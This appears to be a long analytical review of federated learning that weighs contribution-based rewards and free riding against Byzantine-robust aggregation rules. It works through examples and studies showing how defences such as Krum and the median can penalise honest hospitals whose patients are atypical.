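Taik and colleagues are right that free riding is not a question of algorithmic fairness, which concerns how a model treats people. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, distinguishes algorithmic fairness from game-theoretic fairness, which concerns how rewards are divided. But a complaint about free riding can still be about fairness, as the fair play argument shows.

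Free riding also fits poorly as a robustness problem, because free riders usually slow training without changing the model it converges to.

Medical ethicists who don't design such schemes also treat this as a fairness issue. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) discusses free riders under the heading of fairness, because developers who can't inspect data struggle to ensure that everyone contributes equitably. The same passage also includes the complaint that hospitals may have to "pay double", first by contributing data and then by paying to use the finished model. Protecting contributors is therefore different from protecting whoever runs the system, and the critics' use of the word "system" can obscure that difference.

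Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, offer a more useful way to sort these cases. They treat contribution-based reward as an example of desert, the theory that people should receive benefits according to their effort or contribution. Desert is one of four theories of distributive justice that they apply to a network of three hospitals training a model to classify brain tumours. Hospital A is the odd one out in the first three cases:

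| Situation | What the network might aim for | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| A is rural and sees few patients | To help the hospital that is worst off | Rawls's difference principle |
| A lacks the money for a good scanner | Similar performance at every hospital | Egalitarianism |
| A has the same funding but chose to spend less on its images | Better performance for the other two | Desert |
| All three make the same effort but see different tumours | The best overall performance | Utilitarianism |

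Of these situations, only the one where hospital A could have done better supports giving it a worse model. Carey and Wu don't claim that any of the theories is right, but their example supports the critics' view that the reason for a low contribution matters. It also suggests that the critics go too far if they mean that penalising low contributors is never fair.

Carey and Wu's method can't determine why a client's data is poor. It weights clients by aleatoric uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from noise in the data, such as measurement error. Carey and Wu use this number to estimate both how disadvantaged a client is and how much it contributes. Blurry images would raise the number whether hospital A couldn't afford a better scanner or had one and didn't bother to use it. The operator chooses which theory of justice to apply by changing the settings, and so must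 already know the hospital's circumstances.

The critics have better evidence for their claim that the word "fairness" obscures a choice. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim et al., 2020) introduced the setting $\rho$ described earlier. Equal sharing, at $\rho = 0$, maximises the group's total welfare but fails the paper's definition of fairness, because larger contributors get nothing extra. An operator who picks a "fair" setting therefore gives up some welfare, which may include patients' health. The paper explains this trade-off, but someone told only that a scheme is fair would not learn of it.

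### Whether robustness research treats honest clients better

The critics contrast the two fields too sharply. They are right that RFFL gives honest clients no way back if it removes them by mistake, but Xu and Lyu did acknowledge that such mistakes can happen.

Many robust aggregation rules, by contrast, have no correction step. Krum, for example, selects the update closest to its neighbours and ignores the others in that round. Another rule takes the median for each parameter separately. Suppose four hospitals' updates would change a parameter by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the clinic's would change it by 3. The median is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the clinic's figure were 0.3. The rule limits the damage an attacker can do, but it also discards most of the information an atypical client contributes. Neither rule labels any client as malicious, so the clinic has no decision to appeal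 and may never learn that the server ignored its update.

*BOBA* (2022) reports tests of such rules on clients that held different mixes of classes. Models trained with Krum or the median failed completely on some classes because the rules favoured some clients' data over others'. The paper proposes a rule to avoid this, which was almost as accurate as ordinary averaging when no attackers were present. So some robustness researchers do try to protect honest clients, but this is not standard in the field. Taik and colleagues cite only a 2023 workshop paper by Touat and Bouchenak as evidence that robustness frameworks include ways to correct mistakes.

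Their own framework supports the same conclusion. It describes robustness mechanisms as "not neutral" and attributes reputational harm mainly to them. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that free riding would be handled more safely if researchers treated it as a robustness problem.

Renaming a penalty doesn't by itself change its effects. If the operator of CFFL described its removal threshold as a security measure, the clinic would receive the same model and its patients the same diagnoses. A new name could help if it led the operator to measure false positives and look for evidence of wrongdoing before acting. But it could also harm the clinic, because being suspected of an attack is more damaging than having a low contribution score.

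Protecting the system also protects people when an attack is real. A poisoned X-ray model can harm patients at every hospital in the federation, so excluding the attacker's updates protects them. Withholding the model from a low contributor protects no patients directly. The critique is therefore much stronger against withholding models than against excluding harmful updates, and Taik and colleagues would have a better argument if they separated the two.

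### Whether anyone asks why a client contributes little

Some incentive researchers have considered clients' circumstances. Taik and colleagues themselves describe a 2020 scheme by Yu, Liu and colleagues that tries to share out clients' "regret", the gap between what a client should have received so far and what it has. According to Lyu and colleagues, the scheme considers clients' costs and waiting time as well as their contributions.

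Madabushi and colleagues designed MURIM to give more weight to under-represented clients when the server combines updates. Clients also report their computing resources, but the server uses these reports partly to check whether clients are telling the truth. Slow clients still earn less, even if they lack the resources to work faster.

A scheme can also protect constrained clients without requiring them to explain a low score. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* compares threshold rewards, which give a client nothing until its contribution reaches a set level, with hybrid schemes that combine a fixed reward and a proportional one. A hybrid scheme guarantees the small clinic a minimum reward, but it may guarantee a free rider the same minimum.

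The criticism is more defensible when limited to schemes such as CFFL and RFFL, which set penalties from a score alone and give clients no way to explain it. The claim that nobody asks clients for an explanation is too strong.

### Parties of equal power

The critics' concession about equal power may apply to many of today's federations. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described groups of similarly sized companies that expect roughly equal contributions. These companies can negotiate the rules or refuse to join.

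However, equal power between institutions does not protect the people they serve. Taik and colleagues give the example of several banks training a fraud detection model together. Even if the banks have equal power, rewards based on contribution may punish those that serve minority populations, and their customers take no part in the negotiations. If the main objection is that a bank's penalty harms its customers, the concession should depend on whether the customers are protected as well as on how equal the banks are in power.

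### What designers should ask

Taik and colleagues want developers to ask about harm at each stage instead of optimising for one definition of fairness. They also want clients, experts and affected communities to take part in the design. The table applies some of their questions to the federation of hospitals and one small clinic.

| Stage | Question | Applied to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Who is the model for, and whose outcomes matter? | Do the clinic's patients count as much as the hospitals' patients? |
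| Selecting clients | Do the rules exclude anyone? | Does a minimum dataset size keep the clinic out? |
| Aggregating | Whom does the deadline shut out? | Do slow computers make the clinic miss most rounds? |
| Evaluating | Which metrics matter, and to whom? | Does a good average hide poor accuracy at the clinic? |
| Rewarding | What purpose do extra incentives serve? | Could the clinic contribute more if it wanted to? |
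| Defending | What does a false positive cost? | What happens to the clinic's patients if the server excludes it by mistake? |

On the last of these stages, they ask whether excluding a legitimate client would cost more than the risk from an undetected adversary. A simple calculation makes this more precise. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a flagged client is guilty, $C_m$ the cost of letting a guilty client go, and $C_e$ the cost of penalising an innocent one. The penalty does more good than harm on average only if

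$$\pi > \frac{C_e}{C_e + C_m}$$

If missing a client that is poisoning a diagnostic model does, to use an invented figure, ten times as much harm as excluding an honest one, the operator should exclude a suspected poisoner's updates when the chance of guilt is above 1/11, or about 9%. A suspected free rider poses little risk to the model, but withholding the model from an honest clinic could harm patients. If that mistake does five times as much harm as letting a free rider go, also an invented figure, the operator should be more than 83% sure before withholding the model. The same evidence can therefore justify excluding an update but not withholding the model.

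The framework is less useful when its questions have conflicting answers. For example, a rule may benefit a large hospital's patients but harm the clinic's patients. Taik and colleagues leave resolving conflicts between kinds of fairness to future work.

### Responses and later work

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the critique. Its concern for weaker institutions was already common in healthcare. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a 2026 review, found that 19 of 38 studies dealt with fairness between clients. According to the review, these studies rest on the principle that every institution, whatever its size or resources, deserves a model that works equitably for its patients. This principle is close to the opposite of collaborative fairness.

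*CoRe-Fed* (2026) still uses the usual definition of collaborative fairness and calls its weighting a "reward-penalty mechanism". The mechanism gives more weight to clients that have taken part less often in recent rounds, which could help a clinic with a poor connection. But it also favours clients whose internal representations of the data align with the shared model's, which could disadvantage a clinic with unusual patients.

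*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) describes contribution scores as a way both to compensate clients and to identify free riders and malicious clients. The critics object to this combination of fairness and security. The paper also points out that a client's score can change considerably when the server switches to a different aggregation method. A clinic could therefore lose its reward or come under suspicion because the operator changed the method.

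Pejo provides the most direct experimental support for the critics' worry that contribution scores undervalue some clients. Contribution scores usually measure how much a client adds to accuracy. Pejo kept the same scoring methods but changed what they measured. One of the methods compares the model trained by all clients with the model trained without client $k$:

$$v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all without } k)$$

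Besides accuracy, Pejo used three measures for $v$: how equally the model gives a particular outcome to people inside and outside a protected group, how well its predictions withstand random noise, and how well they withstand deliberate tampering with the inputs. The experiments used photographs, film reviews and census records, with four or 20 simulated clients.

Clients ranked very differently from one measure to another, and their scores were statistically uncorrelated. Some clients that added a lot to accuracy did nothing for the model's fairness or made it worse, and the reverse also happened. A federation that rewards only accuracy could therefore give its worst model to a client that makes the shared model fairer to the people it serves.

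## How often defences mistake honest clients for attackers

The strength of the objection that penalties hurt honest clients depends on how often defences mistake those clients for attackers. Most defences against poisoning look for updates that differ from the rest, and an honest client with unusual data also sends such updates.

### Four robust aggregation rules

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) that no weighted sum of updates, including a plain average, can withstand even one attacker, who can always send an update large enough to move the total anywhere. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few updates can move the result.

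Take a single parameter and five clients, whose updates would change it by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The server assumes that at most one of them is an attacker. The average of all five is 1.44, and the main robust rules give the following results:

- The *coordinate-wise median*, described earlier, gives the middle value, 1.1.
- The *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, one of each for every attacker the server assumes, and averages the rest. Here it drops 0.9 and 3.0 and also gives 1.1.
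- *Krum* keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, which it finds by giving each update a score.
- *Multi-Krum* uses the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

With $n$ clients and $f$ assumed attackers, Krum's score for client $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the client's update and $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it. For five clients and one attacker, that means two neighbours:

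| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 3.24 + 3.61 = 6.85 |

Krum returns 1.0 or 1.1, whose scores tie. Multi-Krum usually keeps $n-f$ updates, so it drops 3.0 and averages the other four, which gives 1.05. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. It does better in experiments, and their paper gives the first proof that it is robust.

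If the 3.0 came from an attacker, Multi-Krum gives the right answer, because 1.05 is the average of the honest updates. But if all five clients are honest, and the 3.0 came from a clinic whose patients call for a larger change, the right answer is 1.44, the average of all five. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases. With these settings, Multi-Krum leaves out a client every round, so it would have dropped the clinic even if its update had been 1.4.

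Treating updates far from the majority as suspicious made sense in the setting where researchers first studied it. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean, assuming that every client's data come from the same distribution. Honest updates then differ only by chance and get closer together as clients collect more data, so an update far from the others probably means something is wrong. This reasoning fails for hospitals with different kinds of patients, because their honest updates also differ for reasons other than chance.

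Blanchard and colleagues list "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers. By that definition, a clinic with unusual patients counts as a failure, so an aggregation rule that ignores it has made no mistake.

### Why differences between clients limit any defence

A better rule can't completely avoid this problem. The usual definition says that a rule $A$ is robust to $f$ attackers if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates,

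$$\lVert A(x_1, \ldots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's result and $\bar{x}_S$, the average of the updates in $S$. The right side is $\kappa$ times the spread of those updates. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

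Suppose four hospitals send 0, a clinic sends 1, and the rule tolerates one attacker. The four hospitals could be the only honest clients. Their updates have no spread, so the right side is zero and the rule must return exactly 0. Every rule that meets the definition must therefore ignore the clinic completely, even if the clinic is honest and the true average is 0.2.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the problem gets worse as the server becomes more cautious. The more attackers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend this to any number of attackers. If the server prepares for $\hat{f}$ attackers and there are really $f$, where $f$ is no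 larger than $\hat{f}$, then $\kappa$ can't be smaller than

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

For six honest hospitals, this minimum is 0.2 if the server prepares for one attacker and 0.5 if it prepares for two. Preparing for too few attackers can be much worse, because the error then has no limit. An operator who is unsure therefore has good reason to guess high, but the extra caution harms honest clients with unusual updates.

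More training doesn't solve the problem either. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a limit on the error that remains however many rounds the server runs. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat{b}}{\hat{n}} \left( \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2 \right)$$

Here $\hat{b}/\hat{n}$ is the share of attackers the rule allows for among the clients selected in a round, $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in training, $K$ is the number of training steps each client takes per round, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients differ. More steps reduce the noise but do not change $\zeta^2$. Allouah and colleagues also show that a server that selects only a few clients per round will sometimes draw a majority of attackers by chance. To be safe, it has to allow for a larger share of attackers than the whole federation contains, which is a particular problem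 for federations of phones.

Differences between clients also help attackers, because a malicious update is easier to hide among honest updates that are already far apart. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes such malicious updates as "increasingly indistinguishable from honest updates". According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), differences in data also reduce the share of attackers that a rule can tolerate to well below half. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to using one shared model for all clients. The corresponding error disappears from the paper's bounds when each client trains its own final layer.

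### What a flag is worth

These results are about worst cases. How likely a flagged client is to be honest also depends on how many attackers there are. Imagine a federation of 100 clients with a detector that catches 90% of malicious clients. It wrongly flags 2% of typical honest clients and 20% of atypical ones. The figures are invented:

| Clients | Number | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
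| Malicious | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Honest, typical | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Honest, atypical | 15 | 20% | 3.0 |
| All | 100 | | 9.1 |

The defence flags about nine clients, and half of them are honest. Atypical clients make up less than a sixth of the honest clients but about two-thirds of those wrongly flagged.

A paper on this detector could truthfully report that it catches 90% of attackers and has a false positive rate under 5%, because it flags only 4.6 of the 95 honest clients. But about half of the clients it flags are honest, which the operator could not learn from those two rates alone. If there were one attacker instead of five, and 84 typical clients, 84% of the flagged clients would be honest.

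Whether a flag that is right about half the time is good enough depends on the penalty. Under the invented figures used earlier, the operator needed to be only 9% sure to exclude a suspected poisoner's updates, so this detector would justify that penalty. It would fall far short of justifying a decision to withhold the model from a suspected free rider, for which the operator needed to be 83% sure.

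Mistakes also add up over many rounds. If the detector's errors were independent from round to round, it would flag 18% of the typical clients and 89% of the atypical ones at least once in ten rounds. A server that permanently expelled clients after one flag would therefore lose most of its atypical clients and their data.

Real errors probably aren't independent. Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, tracked how Krum ranked clients over 40 rounds of training on photographs. It consistently ranked some honest clients below others, even though the data had been divided among them at random. With errors like these, fewer honest clients would ever be flagged than the calculation suggests, but those ranked low would be flagged repeatedly.

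### Error rates in simulations

Tests without any attackers give the clearest view of false positives, because every flag is a mistake. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) includes such tests for nine detectors on five image datasets, with between 100 and 400 simulated clients whose data differed. The share of honest clients flagged per round varied enormously:

| Detector | Honest clients flagged when nobody attacked |
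|---|---|
| FLDetector | 32–48% |
| FLAME | 35–44% |
| FedREDefense | 7–26% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% |
| FreqFed | 11–19% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 3–14% |
| DeepSight | 0–8% |
| SafeFL-ML | 1–8% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0–2% |

The paper proposes the two SafeFL detectors, so its comparison may favour them over the older ones. Its figures are also not quite consistent. SafeFL-ML compares each client's error with the median and, according to the paper, treats half of the clients as suspicious in every round. It should then have flagged about half of the honest clients, but the reported rate is 1% to 8%. The table is probably best read as rough evidence that some well-known detectors flag a large share of honest clients and others flag few.

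The average rate at which a defence mistakes honest clients for attackers can hide much higher rates for some clients. Sun and colleagues therefore checked separately whether their defence kept the honest clients with the highest losses.

All of these clients were simulated. No one knows how often deployed systems misjudge honest clients, and it would be hard to find out. In a simulation, the researcher decides which clients are malicious, but the operator of a real federation would have to investigate each flagged client and some of the others.

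### A test on hospital data

Most experiments divide a standard image dataset among dozens of artificial clients of similar size. A study from November 2026 comes closer to real federations. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used three medical datasets that keep the original division between institutions:

- *Heart disease*, with four hospitals. Cleveland has 41% of the training data, Hungary 35%, a US veterans' hospital 17.5% and Switzerland 6%, which is only 30 patients.
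- *Breast cancer survival*, with six regions, the largest of which has 29% of the data and the smallest 5%.
- *Skin lesions*, with six centres. One of them has 53% of the images and the smallest has 2%.

Malkani tested ordinary averaging and seven robust rules, most of them with and without weighting hospitals by the amount of data they had. Every hospital took a turn as the attacker, and so did every pair of hospitals where a rule allowed it. This came to 54,214 training runs. Another 30,130 planned configurations were impossible because the rule needed more clients than the federation had.

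Krum needs at least $2f+3$ clients to withstand $f$ attackers, so a federation of four hospitals can't use it against even one attacker. The table shows which rules work in federations of this size, and it also covers three more rules. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then takes their trimmed mean. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centered clipping shortens updates that are far from a reference point, without discarding them.

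| Rule | 4 hospitals, 1 attacker | 6 hospitals, 1 attacker | 6 hospitals, 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Trimmed mean | Same as median | Valid | Same as median |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Bulyan | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Geometric median | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Centered clipping | Valid | Valid | Valid |

With four hospitals and two attackers, no robust rule is valid.

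A rule can pass this check and still fail. If the median weights each hospital by its data, a hospital with more than half of the data always supplies the middle value. On the skin lesion data, the weighted median therefore returned the largest centre's update in every round. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell to 43%, compared with 74% under ordinary weighted averaging, even though no client was attacking. The five smaller centres gained almost nothing from taking part. When Malkani left one of them out of training, accuracy on its own patients fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

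### Which hospital loses influence

Malkani then measured how much each hospital influenced the shared model when all were honest but the server was guarding against one attacker. The table compares an equally weighted average with the unweighted median. An influence of 1 means an equal share. The scores are accuracy for heart disease, average accuracy across lesion types for skin, and, for breast cancer, how often the model correctly ranks two patients by survival.

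| Dataset | Client with the least influence under the median | Its influence | Overall score: average → median | Worst-served client: average → median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland, the smallest | 0.49 | 70.9 → 72.8 | 66.6 → 69.8 |
| Breast cancer | US South, the third largest | 0.64 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
| Skin lesions | Centre 0, the largest | 0.48 | 49.6 → 44.3 | 43.8 → 37.1 |

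The smallest hospital lost the most influence on only one of the three datasets. On the other two, larger institutions lost influence and small ones often gained it. Under the geometric median, the smallest skin centre had 1.67 times an equal share of influence, and accuracy there rose from 77% to 91%. The hospitals that lost influence all had updates far from the consensus. Under the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping, influence fell as this distance rose on all three datasets.

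So these rules are more likely to mistake a clinic for an attacker if its patients are unusual than if it is small. Distance is an imperfect sign of unusual patients, though, because a client's update can also be far from the others if it points in the same direction but is longer.

Reducing a client's influence didn't always make the model worse. The median gave Switzerland half the influence it would have had if all clients counted equally, yet the heart disease model improved both overall and at the hospital where it performed worst. On the skin data, however, reducing the influence of the centre with more than half of the images made the model worse for almost every centre.

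Krum did worst of the rules because it keeps only one update per round. On breast cancer it selected Canada, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would imply, and the overall score fell from 82 to 69. On skin lesions the score fell from 49.6 to 23.2. Multi-Krum lost much less overall, but it excluded one skin-lesion centre from every round. When nobody attacked, centered clipping scored within 0.2 points of the plain average on breast cancer and skin lesions and 2.5 points above it on heart disease.

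On skin lesions, the median is hard to justify as a precaution against attack. When all hospitals were honest, it scored 5.3 points lower than plain averaging. One attacker lowered plain averaging's score by a mean of 9.4 points, to 40.2, and lowered the robust rules' scores by between 2.2 and 5.5 points. Even if the median lost only 2.2 points, it would have scored 42.1, just 1.9 points better than plain averaging. In that case, an operator would need to think an attack about 74% likely before the median became the better choice.

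### Missing data and attack damage

When a large hospital turns malicious, the federation suffers twice, because it loses that hospital's honest data and also receives harmful updates. Malkani separated the two by training the model again without the hospital:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss when the hospital is absent} + \text{further loss when it attacks}$$

The table gives both parts in percentage points. A negative number is a gain.

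| Attacking client | FedAvg, weighted by data: absent / attack | Median, unweighted: absent / attack | Median, weighted: absent / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart, 41% of data) | 1.9 / 15.7 | 19.1 / −0.3 | 4.5 / 4.3 |
| Hungary (heart, 35%) | 1.9 / 12.6 | 17.6 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| Northeast (breast cancer, 29%) | 3.5 / 25.8 | 4.4 / 3.6 | 4.7 / 7.9 |
| Centre 0 (skin, 53%) | 15.9 / 17.6 | 7.5 / 3.8 | 11.4 / 25.1 |

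On heart disease and skin lesions, the unweighted median lost accuracy mainly because of the missing data. An ordinary stress test would have shown accuracy falling by 19 points when Cleveland attacked, and someone might have concluded that the defence had failed even though it had blocked the attack.

The first number in each pair is also the loss from excluding an honest hospital by mistake, so these results can replace the invented figures in the earlier calculation. Under FedAvg, the federation loses 1.9 points by excluding Cleveland when it is honest and 15.7 by keeping it when it attacks. The operator should therefore exclude Cleveland's updates if the probability that it is attacking is above $1.9/(1.9+15.7)$, or 11%. For the largest skin centre, the threshold is 47%, because the model depends so heavily on its images.

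Under the unweighted median, there is no good case for excluding Cleveland on suspicion. Exclusion gains nothing if Cleveland is an attacker, because the median has already countered the attack, and it loses 19 points if Cleveland is honest. An operator who already uses a robust rule therefore needs much stronger evidence before also removing a large hospital.

These thresholds are based only on the shared model's overall score, but the score can drop far more for the excluded hospital's own patients. When Malkani tested models on those patients, the drop reached 34 points for heart disease, 15 for breast cancer and 42 for skin lesions, depending on the rule and the hospital. A clinic's patients would face roughly this loss if the server ignored the clinic's updates but still sent it the model.

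A defence can increase the harm an attack does to an honest client. In one of Malkani's attacks, the malicious hospital keeps each parameter within one standard deviation of the honest average so that its update doesn't stand out. On heart disease, this attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 0.3 points under the plain average and by 9.5 points under the median. The median depends on the order of the values, so an update near the middle of a widely spread group can change which value is the median.

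Malkani fixed the main settings in advance and first reproduced published results for all three datasets, which makes the study more trustworthy than most. But it covers only three federations and simple, mostly linear models, and all the attacks were simulated. The breast cancer results are the least certain, since only 32 patients in the test data died. Malkani also assumes that hospitals report their true number of patients, but a malicious hospital could exaggerate its number and gain even more control over the weighted rules.

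### Conflict with fairness between clients

Performance fairness and robust aggregation conflict. Fairness rules such as q-fair learning give more influence to clients the model performs poorly for, while robust rules often discount those same clients because their updates are far from the majority's. Rance and Svoboda argue that combining the two therefore tends to undo the benefits of both.

They show this in a very small example without attackers. Six clients train a model that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if either input is 1. Five clients have only examples that start with 1. The sixth is the only one with examples of the input (0, 1). Ordinary averaging learned the whole task. Krum and the trimmed mean both treated the sixth client as malicious, and the model never learned its special case:

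| Rule | Accuracy on all data | On the five similar clients' data | On the sixth client's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum or trimmed mean | 92% | 100% | 50% |

The model's overall accuracy is 92%, but its accuracy for the sixth client is only 50%. A fairness rule applied after the filter couldn't fix this, because it can't give more weight to an update that the filter has discarded.

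Rance and Svoboda designed this example to be extreme. On census records, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data grew by only 0.5 points under Krum and 2 points under the trimmed mean. They accept that a robust rule may cause negligible unfairness on some tasks, but say it is difficult to predict which ones.

Using no defence can also be unfair. Rance and Svoboda built an attack in which one client predicts what the others will send, then sends whatever will replace the shared model with its own. They used it to train a photograph classifier that was good at two classes and poor at the rest. Without a defence, the gap between the two sets of classes grew by 85 points. Krum and the trimmed mean kept the increase to about 6 points, though overall accuracy still fell from 92% to between 63% and 64%. If such attacks are likely, a robust rule may be fairer even for atypical clients.

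A filter that rejects updates for making the model less fair, however far they are from the others, stopped the attack almost completely. But in a second small example, where again only one of six clients had any data on a particular input, the filter lowered accuracy on that client's data from 100% to 75%. Learning something new can make a model less fair before making it fairer, and the filter accepted or rejected each update based on its immediate effect.

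The conflict can extend to group fairness. According to Malkani's summary, Touat and Bouchenak's 2023 workshop paper, *Towards Robust and Bias-Free Federated Learning*, found that robust aggregation led to unfairness between demographic groups on tabular data. But the connection is less direct than for performance fairness. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that a single client may hold data from several groups, so a client can't be treated as a proxy for a sex or a race. Whether ignoring a clinic harms a protected group depends on who its patients are and whether its data contain information about the group that the hospitals' data lack.

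Rance and Svoboda's most general argument is that no filter based on unusual updates alone can accept every honest client and reject every attacker. In the example with six clients, suppose the task had been to copy the first input, so that the right answer for (0, 1) was 0. The five similar clients would have sent the same updates, because all their examples start with 1 and the answer to each is 1 under either task. If the sixth client also sent the same update as before, it would now train the model to give a wrong answer. A filter that accepts this update under the original task must also accept it under the new one.

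The argument applies to a server that can judge clients only by their updates. With a few trusted examples of the input (0, 1), the server could tell an honest client from an attacker. For a clinic with rare cases, the operator would need labelled X-rays of those cases, and the clinic may be their only source.

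## Whether low contribution shows bad faith or lack of resources

A contribution score estimates how much a client helped the model, but the operator cannot tell from the score or the update why a client helped so little. Unusual updates pose much the same problem. A hospital that saved money by training on a tenth of its X-rays could get the same score as a clinic that trained on all of the few it has. Researchers' definitions of a free rider often blur this distinction by including clients that are unable to contribute.

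### Definitions that include inability

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues class free riding as an attack but attribute it partly to a lack of data or computing power. Xu and Lyu give the cost of computing as a motive. This wording makes it easy to treat the lack of resources, rather than the faked update, as the offence.

Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, classify attacks by the adversary's aim, and one possible result is slower training. A clinic with an old computer can also slow training, and it differs from the attacker only in its aim.

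Other definitions require pretence, though not always consistently. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* first describes a free rider as a client that avoids training and submits fake updates. It then adds the "dynamic" free rider, which trains honestly at first and later reduces or stops its contribution while still receiving the model. That wording would also cover a hospital that loses part of its computing budget and openly cuts its training from five passes over its data to one. But every free rider in the experiments fakes its updates, so the results don't show how S2-WEF would treat this hospital.

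*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* describes a "non-adversarial free-rider" that copies its few examples until its dataset looks average in size. This client is even closer to an honest one. Suppose it has 100 images and copies each one 20 times. One pass over the resulting 2,000 images is almost the same training as 20 passes over the original 100, which FedAvg would allow. The client misreports only the size of its dataset, and the paper's scores don't use that number, so they would probably also flag a clinic that openly trained 20 times on its 100 images.

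In the paper's test, the server flagged clients whose scores were far below or above the median. It detected the free riders reliably from the middle of training onwards, but mistakenly flagged some honest clients in the early rounds. The test shows that the scores can find a client with scarce data, but not that they can find a dishonest one.

It helps to ask separately whether a client could have contributed more and whether it misrepresented what it did:

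| | Told the truth | Misrepresented its work |
|---|---|---|
| Could have contributed more | Gives little, but openly | Fakes training to save effort |
| Could not have contributed more | Constrained client | Fakes training to avoid losing the model |

The clinic in the bottom right corner deserves some blame, because it could have told the operator that it was unable to train instead of faking a contribution. But a harsh penalty for low contribution can encourage the deception it was meant to punish. If a client is certain to lose the model by admitting it can't train, its only chance of keeping the model is to fake a contribution and hope that this goes unnoticed. A client has nothing to gain from faking if it can sit out a round without losing the model.

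### How three scores rank the same clinic

Even whether a client contributed little depends on how contribution is measured. Suppose hospitals A and B treat similar patients, while clinic C sees rare cases. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each combination of clients would add to an untrained model.

| Clients | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|
| A alone | 20 |
| B alone | 20 |
| C alone | 5 |
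| A and B | 24 |
| A and C | 28 |
| B and C | 28 |
| All three | 32 |

The hospitals largely duplicate each other, so the second one adds only 4 points to the first. The clinic can't train a good general model alone, but it adds 8 points to either hospital or to both.

A client's *standalone* score is what it achieves alone, and its *leave-one-out* score is what the federation would lose without it. The *Shapley value* averages what a client adds across the six orders in which the clients could join. Each hospital adds 20 points in two of those orders, 23 in one and 4 in the other three, for an average of 12.5. The last two columns below show how good a model each client would get if the best scorer received the full 32-point model and the others received models in proportion to their scores.

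| Measure | Score of each hospital | Score of the clinic | Model for each hospital | Model for the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 20 | 5 | 32 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Shapley | 12.5 | 7 | 32 | 17.9 |

The clinic comes last on two measures and first on the other. Under leave-one-out, each hospital would get a worse model than it could train alone, because the other hospital makes it look replaceable. All these figures assume that the test data include the clinic's rare cases. Without those cases, the clinic's 8 points could disappear even if its data and work stayed the same.

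None of the three measures depends on effort. The clinic would get the same scores whether it trained on all its X-rays or withheld half of them and still trained an equally good model.

Secure aggregation makes contributions harder to score because it hides the individual updates that most scores need. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, explain that the server then can't work out what the model would be like without the clinic. The clinic can, since it knows its own update, but it could exaggerate its score when reporting it. They propose a score called Everybody-Else, which is based on measurements the other clients make.

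For client $i$, it averages two quantities over every other client $j$: how much better the full model is than $j$'s own model, and how much the federation achieves without $j$. It then rescales the results so that they add up to the total. In the example, the hospitals get 11.1 each and the clinic gets 9.8, a much smaller gap than under the Shapley value.

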